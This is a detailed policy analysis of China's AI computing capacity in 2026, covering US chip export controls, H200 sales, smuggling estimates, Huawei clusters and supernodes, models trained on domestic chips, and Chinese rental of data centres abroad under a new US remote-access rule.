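Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips to fit the rules. Washington restricted one of them, the H800, in October 2023. Its successor, the H20, was much slower but had fast memory, which made it good for serving models. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100 equivalents, before Washington began requiring licences for them in April 2025. Even if one company had owned them all, it would have had slightly less computing power than a current-scale run needs.

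Washington reopened sales of the H20 in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports, and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and faster memory. McGuire warned that getting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a single year until 2028 at the earliest.

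Far fewer chips than that arrived. The US government began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Many went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

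In July, a senior US official told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to send more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by then, and that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale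 imports.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress said that licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would buy only 60,000 to 80,000 chips, and the US official's testimony makes large shipments before that quarter unlikely. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the figure may be wrong. If the 600,000 chips exist, they could supply two current-scale runs, but only if Beijing let them in and their buyers pooled them.

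As of early December 2026, US policy permits some H200 sales, but Nvidia is shipping none. Confirmed arrivals on the mainland total tens of thousands of chips. Beijing says it aims to reduce dependence on US technology. McGuire argued in late 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to win access to better chips. That explanation looks weaker now that Beijing has held back most of the H200s too.

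### Estimating what smugglers bring in

Smuggling may have brought more computing power into China than legal imports have. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled total is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of the same quantity.

One estimate of the computing power smuggled into China starts from where chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's own inventory found only about 86,000 of them, and the missing chips would amount to about 111,000 H100e.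 Epoch reduced the total to allow for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate starts from the black market inside China. Epoch multiplied the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After allowing for buyers who bypass the sellers, Epoch got a median of 700,000 H100e.

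The detection rate is largely guesswork. Epoch drew on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a rate anywhere from 10% to 80%. The Megaspeed case is also unresolved. Singapore decided in November 2026 not to prosecute the company's head, while US authorities said they would keep investigating, according to headlines carried with Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Epoch's range already allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

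ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 H100e falls well within Epoch's range, but both drew on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro news alone.

Smuggled chips may also be hard to combine into a large cluster. Nvidia would not service them, and many of the deals journalists found involved only a few hundred or a few thousand chips. But the Supermicro case shows that much larger flows exist, and many of those chips were B200s, which are far better for training than anything Huawei makes.

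A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may make smuggling harder. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts many US-owned operations. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to accept orders from designers without US approval, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Huawei got its TSMC dies through such an order, placed by another company.

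### The national stock

ChinaTalk put all the sources together and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, a little over a third of it rented abroad.

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| **Inside China** | **1.8 million** | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1,800,000 |
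| **Total** | **2.8 million** | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The ranges are wide, so the close match may be partly luck. An official speech, which a reader pointed out in a comment under the article, put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops, or 1.59e21 operations per second, at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside the country. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals half as much.

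Huawei's expected 2026 output would raise the stock inside China to about 2.7 million H100e by the end of the year. Other Chinese makers, the H200s and this year's smuggling would add to that, so the rough estimate of 3 million based on Epoch's world total looks reasonable.

China's stock of 2.7 million H100e is nearly eleven times what a current-scale run needs, but dozens of companies each own part of it, and much of it is already serving users. It also includes H20s, several generations of Ascends and smuggled B200s, which differ in speed and software, so engineers would struggle to combine them in one run. For a current-scale run, a host using one kind of chip would have to put about a tenth of the country's total computing capacity into one network at 30% utilisation, or about a fifth at 15%. A next-generation run would need more than China's entire stock even on the baseline assumptions.

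## Clusters operating in China

None of the Chinese sites in Epoch AI's published estimates has half of the 250,000 H100 equivalents that a current-scale run needs. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking very large numbers of them, and China has the electricity to run them.

### The largest known sites

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100 equivalents. The data centre company VNET runs the campus and has said it is for large language model work, including training. ByteDance may own and use the chips, though Epoch calls that speculative. The table shows how long this campus and two others would each take to finish a current-scale run of 1.3e27 FLOP at 30% utilisation.

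| Site | Chips | Computing power | IT power | Run in 8-bit arithmetic | Run in 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab (VNET) | Ascend 910C | 123,000 H100e | 221 MW | 210 days | 410 days |
| Horinger (Huawei) | Mostly Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 310 days | 630 days |
| Zhangbei (Alibaba) | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW | 790 days | 1,580 days |
| Ulanqab, projected for late 2027 | Ascend 910C | 388,000 | 700 MW | 65 days | 130 days |
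| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | Ascend 910C and 950DT | 141,000 | 351 MW | 180 days | 360 days |

On the baseline assumptions, one H100e performs about 5.1e19 FLOP a day. Horinger's 81,000 H100e perform about 4.2e24 FLOP a day, so a current-scale run would take about 310 days there. Ulanqab would need about 210 days, which is within the nine months that Epoch considers the longest worthwhile run.

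These 8-bit times are probably too optimistic for the Ascend 910C. Developers who train in 8 bits use a floating-point format called FP8 because it covers a wide range of values. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the 910C has no built-in support for FP8 and does its 8-bit arithmetic on whole numbers. A run on these chips would therefore probably use 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed. On that basis, no Chinese site in the table can finish a current-scale run within nine months today.

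Ulanqab could host a frontier training run after its planned expansion, if its tenant can get the chips. Epoch projects the site's 2027 computing capacity by multiplying the power of the planned buildings by the efficiency of Huawei's 910C chip. Filling the buildings would take about 350,000 more 910Cs, roughly four-fifths of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei will probably have used up its foreign memory for that chip by then.

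Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is the site analysts have described in most detail. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They ruled out the northern zone because its buildings have too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing hardware, and three of them were already running. Epoch AI then reduced the estimates by about a quarter because only 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use.

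Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90% range for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the 310-day run could take from 180 to 700 days on the same assumptions. The site's capacity is now 5.5% of Colossus 2's. Epoch expects the fourth building to open this month, which should bring the share back to Cottier and Bye's figure of 7% unless Colossus 2 has grown again. One report suggests that the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but Huawei has not confirmed this.

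Alibaba's Zhangbei site uses almost exactly as much electricity as Horinger but has only 40% of Horinger's computing power, probably because Zhangbei uses the slow H20 chip.

Together, the three sites have about 236,000 H100e, which is just short of the baseline for a current-scale run and only about 8% of the computing power in China. Cottier and Bye searched widely for other large sites and concluded that only Ulanqab and Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, were likely to match or exceed Horinger. If they are right, most of China's chips are in smaller clusters.

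How Chinese companies acquire data centres may help to explain this. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracked more than 1,000 facilities, found that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's data centre capacity and rents nearly all of what it occupies. State-owned telecom companies own about a third of the national total. But these shares cover data centres of every kind, most of which were not built for AI. One confirmed telecom site with AI chips is much smaller than Horinger. Alibaba and China Telecom opened it in southern China with 10,000 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips (Joshi, 2026, *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*). The evidence on Tencent is mostly financial. The combined capital spending of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu reached $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the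 figure a year earlier.

DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek could train in 8-bit precision (FP8), which the 950DT supports. A current-scale run would then take about 320 days at 30% utilisation. The order would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year.

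### How Huawei links its chips

Engineers need more chips to do the same work when each chip is slower, and more data has to travel between them, so the links must be better. Huawei groups its chips into supernodes, with links so fast that the chips in each group behave like one machine. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 chips in a single rack, mostly with copper cables. Copper carries signals at these speeds for only a metre or two, so Huawei uses optical fibre to spread its supernodes over many racks.

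The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes twelve racks with 32 chips each and four more racks for networking. Any chip can communicate directly with any other. This takes 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, or eighteen for each AI chip. Each module uses power to convert between electrical signals and light, and is another part that can fail.

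One CloudMatrix has about 290 H100e, compared with 180 for Nvidia's rack, but uses about four times as much power. Nvidia's rack delivers 2.3 times as much performance per watt according to Tom's Hardware, and 2.6 times as much according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

In 2025, Huawei announced two much larger supernodes, the Atlas 950 and Atlas 960, along with a SuperCluster that would join 64 Atlas 950s. The systems it has delivered so far are smaller.

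| System | Announced size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 chips, 290 H100e | More than 1,000 supernodes in use, according to Huawei |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 chips, 4,100 H100e | On sale as a 1,024-chip system with about 500 H100e |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | About 520,000 chips, 260,000 H100e | Announced |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 chips, 15,300 H100e | Shown with 4,096 chips, about 4,000 H100e |

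TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei gave the number of 910C supernodes in use at its annual conference in September and said that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. A thousand full-size CloudMatrix systems would have about 290,000 H100e, more than a current-scale run needs under the baseline assumptions. But Huawei sells them to many customers, so they do not form one cluster.

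Huawei's cloud business began renting out the 1,024-chip Ascend 950 system in China on 30 September and planned to offer it worldwide from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The system has an eighth as many chips as Huawei announced for the Atlas 950. Its size is also the maximum for the Atlas 850, an air-cooled system from the same product range, which Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes.

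The SuperCluster would be the first of these products able to host a current-scale run by itself, since it would have slightly more H100e than the baseline. Huawei cannot have built one with this year's 950DTs, because a SuperCluster needs about 520,000 and Epoch expects only 320,000. The full SuperCluster would also need over 900 MW of IT power at the ratio Epoch assumes for Horinger's next building, more than Stargate Abilene has.

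Larger supernodes would still help with a big run, because fewer connections would have to use the slower network between them. A current-scale run would need about 500 of the 1,024-chip systems but only about 60 full-size Atlas 950s. Meituan, a Chinese company that trained a large model on domestic chips, says it increased training throughput by about 30% by organising the chips into groups of up to 48 servers with fast links inside each group.

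Huawei is also trying to reduce the power used by optical links. The 4,096-chip Atlas 960 uses 5,500 optical units placed close to the chips instead of 40,000 ordinary modules. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts per chip, and brings availability to 99.8%. It has moved the launch of the 960DT, the first version of the system's chip, forward to the first quarter of 2027.

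Even at 99.8% availability, the more systems a run uses, the more often at least one of them is down. A current-scale run would need about 62 of these systems. If they failed independently, all 62 would be working at once about 88% of the time. A next-generation run would need about 970, and all of them would be working only about 14% of the time. Engineers can keep spare machines ready, but the run still loses some computing time whenever a machine fails.

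### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

The best evidence that Chinese chips can train a large model is LongCat-2.0, released in June 2026 by Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the same as DeepSeek's flagship. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) describes it as the biggest model any company had trained on Chinese hardware. Meituan says it pre-trained the model from scratch on more than 50,000 chips and used them for the later training stages too.

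LongCat-2.0's total parameter count makes its training run look larger than it was, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that about 48 billion parameters, or 3% of the total, are active for each token on average. Cunningham estimates that training took about 1e25 FLOP. A current-scale run is 130 times larger.

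Meituan has not named the chip, but its software includes Huawei's communication library, which suggests it used Ascends. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that many observers infer the 910C, while Cunningham favours the older 910B because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. The disagreement may depend on whether a 910C is counted as one chip or two, since each of its two dies has 64 gigabytes, the same as a 910B.

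Meituan does not disclose its utilisation either. It says its engineers raised utilisation 1.5-fold and cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%, but gives no starting point for either figure. A rough estimate is possible because 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports a steady training speed of more than a trillion tokens a day. At six operations per token for each active parameter, a trillion tokens take 2.9e23 FLOP. Over a day on 50,000 chips, that is about 67 trillion useful operations per second per chip. A single 910C die has a 16-bit peak of about 376 trillion, so utilisation was about 18% if Meituan's chip count refers to dies, or about 9% if it refers to whole 910Cs. Both estimates are slightly low, because Meituan says "more than" a trillion and the six-operation rule leaves out some of the work.

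At that speed, Meituan's cluster would need about twelve years to complete a training run at current scale. It has a fifth as many chips as the H100e baseline, and each chip does about a ninth of the useful work the baseline assumes for one H100e.

The run shows that Chinese engineers can keep tens of thousands of domestic chips working together. Meituan says it never had to restore an earlier version of the model because training went wrong. Its engineers made calculations exactly repeatable and checked memory for random errors, which would otherwise be hard to trace in a cluster this size. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible. The model does well on Meituan's own coding tests, but on third-party benchmarks it scores near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

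Huawei has reported a higher utilisation of 30% on a smaller cluster, where it trained its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. That matches the baseline in the hosting formula, but Huawei's own engineers tuned both the model and the system. A frontier training run at current scale would need more than fifty times as many chips.

DeepSeek's models provide weaker evidence, because the reports mostly concern later stages of training. The Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, V4-Pro, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The team reportedly adjusted all of the model's parameters, which is much more demanding than training a small add-on. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a research paper that appears to describe the same project, supports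 a narrower claim. The engineers used V4-Pro's training workload to speed up individual operations on the chips, but ran their post-training experiments on the smaller V4-Flash. Faster operations help, but do not show what utilisation a whole run would reach.

This was useful engineering at a small scale. A thousand 910Cs have 128,000 gigabytes of memory, several times what training a model of this size usually requires. But they provide only about 760 H100e of compute, or 0.3% of what a current-scale run needs, and the team started with a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained.

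DeepSeek has about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said they were equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham estimates that they could serve DeepSeek's current users and do much of its post-training. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training of its V4 models, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which stage. There is no utilisation figure, and the transcript doesn't show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

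Cunningham argues that Liang's ratio of four to one is reasonable for serving users but too favourable to Huawei for training. A GB300, one of Nvidia's recent chips, has about five times the arithmetic speed of a 950DT on paper, but probably does eight to ten times as much useful work in a large training run. Time lost to failures and to delays between chips accounts for the difference.

Cunningham applies these assumptions to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider a frontier model. K3 probably took about 2.4e25 FLOP to pre-train, although Moonshot has not disclosed the training data's size. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete such a run in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). At the same speed per chip, DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 would take about 15 days.

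A current-scale run is 54 times larger than K3's. By the same estimate, completing it in 100 days would take about 1.3 million 950DTs, four times as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The hosting formula gives only 500,000, because it assumes 30% utilisation with no time lost to failures. Domestic chips can therefore probably train the kind of model Chinese developers release today, but matching the largest US runs of 2026 would require a much larger cluster than anyone in China is known to have.

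### What abundant electricity can make up for

Electricity is China's one clear advantage in AI, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). China's grid companies plan to spend more than 5 trillion yuan (about $746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. Everlyn and colleagues report that data centre developers face few power shortages or protests. China has more than 24 GW of data centres of all kinds and another 20 GW with planned completion dates, while the United States has 56 GW in place.

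Much of the new capacity is in windy, sparsely populated regions. Developers plan nearly 90 data centres in the city of Ulanqab alone, according to China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of a CNN report. One of them, the energy company Envision's Galaxy Campus, will take power directly from wind farms and store some of it in batteries. Remote sites are less suitable for answering users quickly, but distance from users matters little for a training run.

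China also has many empty data centres, but few would be useful for a frontier training run. Modern AI servers need more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary equipment, according to Cottier and Bye, so a host could not simply fill the empty halls with Huawei's Ascend chips.

Huawei's chips need more power for the same computing capacity. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt and Ulanqab about 560, while Colossus 2 gets nearly 1,200. At Horinger's ratio, a current-scale run would need about 310 MW more than one on Nvidia's GB200s. That is about 1% of the capacity of China's data centres. Over 100 days, the extra electricity, including cooling, would cost about $60 million at an assumed 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, which is little compared with the cost of the run, at least $0.9 billion on rented H100s.

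The hardware is far more expensive than the electricity. Epoch's estimates of total investment come to about $79,000 per H100e at Horinger and $32,000 at Colossus 2. For a cluster of 250,000 H100e, the difference is almost $12 billion.

China's lower construction costs do not close this gap either. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data centre, excluding computing hardware, would cost about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. But a Chinese host using Ascend chips would need well over twice as many megawatts as a US host using Nvidia chips for the same computing power. At those prices, the Chinese host would spend about $3.2 billion on buildings for a current-scale run, and the US host about $2.2 billion.

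Newer Ascend chips may not be more power-efficient for training. Epoch expects Horinger's next building, with 950DTs, to add only 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or about 270 per megawatt. But Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300 when serving users. The two estimates are compatible because H100e measures only arithmetic, while generating text depends heavily on memory speed, where the 950DT is relatively strong. Chinese companies could therefore need much more power than they would with Nvidia chips to train their models, but little more to serve them.

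For a current-scale run, China's electricity supply can make up for inefficient chips if a host can get enough of them. A next-generation run would be much harder. At Horinger's efficiency, it would need about 8 GW, a third of China's current data centre capacity. China could plausibly build that much over several years, but the run would also need more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs, about twelve times as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

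## Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad

Until November 2026, US export controls restricted who could buy an advanced chip and where it could go, but mostly did not restrict who could use it over a network. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally own. ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals make up over a third of China's computing power. Many of the rented chips are more advanced than any that China can make or legally import.

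### How a company rents a chip it cannot buy

Chinese companies rent chips that a cloud company from outside China has bought and installed in a third country, often in a building that another company runs. A Chinese company would struggle to buy the chips itself because, under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), US officials presume that they will refuse a licence to any buyer headquartered in China, even if the chips would stay elsewhere. The law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that renting out chips from Southeast Asia and the Middle East grew into a business of its own because the controls did not generally cover it.

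The customer signs a contract for a set number of chips over a set period. A developer planning a large training run will usually reserve whole servers for months or years, since it needs them on one network and can't share them with other customers. The contract typically sets the price, the minimum uptime, and the conditions under which the provider may suspend service.

The customer's engineers then log in from China, copy their software and training data to the site, and start the run. The 160 trillion tokens assumed for a current-scale run would take up about 640 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could deliver them in six days. The finished model, with 10 trillion parameters of one byte each, would take a little over two hours to send back.

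ChinaTalk nevertheless doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because signals are delayed over long distances. A reader objected in the comments, probably rightly. During a run, the chips constantly exchange data inside the site, but they need almost nothing from China. Delay would matter much more if a developer tried to combine chips in Malaysia with chips in China. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

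The provider can see how many chips are busy, how much electricity they draw and how much data enters and leaves. Thousands of chips working together for weeks suggest a training run. But if the customer controls the whole server, the provider ordinarily can't tell what the model is for without inspecting the machines. It may not know who the customer is, because a subsidiary or reseller can sign the contract.

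### Who uses Johor and Batam

Nusajaya, the only known site outside the United States with enough chips for a current-scale run, is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The data centre company DayOne runs it. Epoch AI estimates that the campus grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 280,000 in January 2026. Epoch first projected 490,000 for October and has since raised its estimate to 584,000. DayOne also has a smaller campus in Johor, at Kempas. On the Indonesian island of Batam, also close to Singapore, Oracle doubled its site from 40,000 to 84,000 H100e in April 2026.

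Epoch names Oracle as the owner of the chips at Batam but no user. For Nusajaya it names neither.

The public evidence does not establish who the tenants are at either site. Many people assume they are Chinese, and some may be. ChinaTalk's list of suspected Chinese rentals includes a large cluster in Johor that it attributes to ByteDance and Oracle. That cluster could be at Nusajaya, but Johor has other data centres, and Oracle rents chips to customers from many countries.

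### How much Chinese developers rent

The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips to China, also sells computing power to Chinese companies from sites in Southeast Asia, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance gained access to Nvidia chips through a provider called Aolani Cloud, according to ChinaTalk.

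These cases are good evidence that Chinese companies have access to data centres abroad, but weaker evidence that they train models there. Alibaba could have used its chips in Johor to train a model, to serve customers in the region, or both. Documenting a frontier run abroad would require the name of the model, the site and the number of chips, which Chinese developers have little reason to publish.

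Two analysts have tried to estimate the total.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000–1.8 million |
| King | About 670,000 H100e | 670,000–9 million |

ChinaTalk assigns a range to each known or suspected rental, then adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound adds up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, and subtracting capacity set aside for US frontier labs leaves 11 million. Further deductions bring the upper bound to 9 million.

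That upper bound measures the computing available for anyone to rent, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese companies used. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's figure may be higher largely because it allows for undiscovered rentals. The two estimates rely on similar press reports, so they are not independent. Cloud companies could settle the question, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest US providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, none would say.

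When ChinaTalk published its median estimate in spring 2026, Nusajaya and Batam had at most about 364,000 H100e between them. Even if Chinese companies had rented every chip at both sites, nearly two-thirds of the estimated total would have been elsewhere.

ChinaTalk's median estimate would be enough for four current-scale training runs if the chips for each run were on one network, but even the top of its range is less than half of what a next-generation run needs.

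### What US law allows

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, concluded in 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In May 2025, however, the bureau warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a customer would train a model for military use or weapons of mass destruction, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*.

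The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes much of the gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the licence.

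Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. On the baseline assumptions, that many chips would take about 90 years to complete a current-scale run, and about 20 months to perform the computation Cunningham estimates for pre-training Kimi K3. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by spreading a cluster over several buildings.

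| Use by a Chinese company | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Up to about 760 H100e at a foreign site | No licence needed under this rule |
| A larger rental that began before the rule | Provider has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence |
| A new, larger rental abroad | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |
| Commercial recommendation systems | Exempt at any size |
| Chips inside the United States | Apparently not covered |

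The exemption for recommendation systems could weaken the rule considerably. ByteDance's apps depend on software that recommends videos, so the company has a legitimate reason to rent many chips. If it used them to train a language model, it would lose the exemption, but a provider that can't see what the servers are running might not notice.

The last row of the table reflects the rule's scope. The rule applies to exports and to later transfers in foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that stays in Texas. Chinese companies can apparently still rent computing power from US cloud providers' data centres in the United States, subject to older restrictions on military and other uses.

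Whether the rule would survive a court challenge is also uncertain. Senator Dave McCormick (2025) said the bureau "has no authority to require a license" for training on rented chips. The rule partly avoids this problem by regulating chip shipments, over which the bureau clearly has authority. The bureau's case is weaker for chips that were already abroad. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

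Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use directly. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields reports that the bill's definition covers any foreign person who uses a controlled chip over a network from another location, which seems to include chips inside the United States. The Senate had not voted on its version by late July, and in mid-November Tang still reported only the House's approval. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the US think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

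A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would only let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

### How Malaysia has responded

Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, but projects that rely on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stopped even before the US rule appeared, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

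Malaysia's government has chosen to cooperate with Washington. On 12 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Six days later, he said operators should comply with the new US rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

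Malaysia also asked Washington to explain how the rule applies to services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). It plans to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it has the official requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

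The rule gives Malaysia a strong reason to follow through. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that new chips for Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries now need a licence unless they are going to a US-owned company, and that the US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and further controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Oracle can therefore expand in Batam without a licence if its suppliers file monthly reports, but it would need one if it planned to rent a large share of the chips to a Chinese company.

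### Whether rented chips would survive a crisis

Unlike planned clusters, rented chips are already installed and running. A current-scale run would take 43 days on all of Nusajaya, or about 90 days on the 280,000 H100e that were there in January. The US rule also gives existing providers 90 days to get a licence, and 74 of those days were left on 5 December. A next-generation run at Nusajaya would take about 22 months, and the tenant could lose access at any point.

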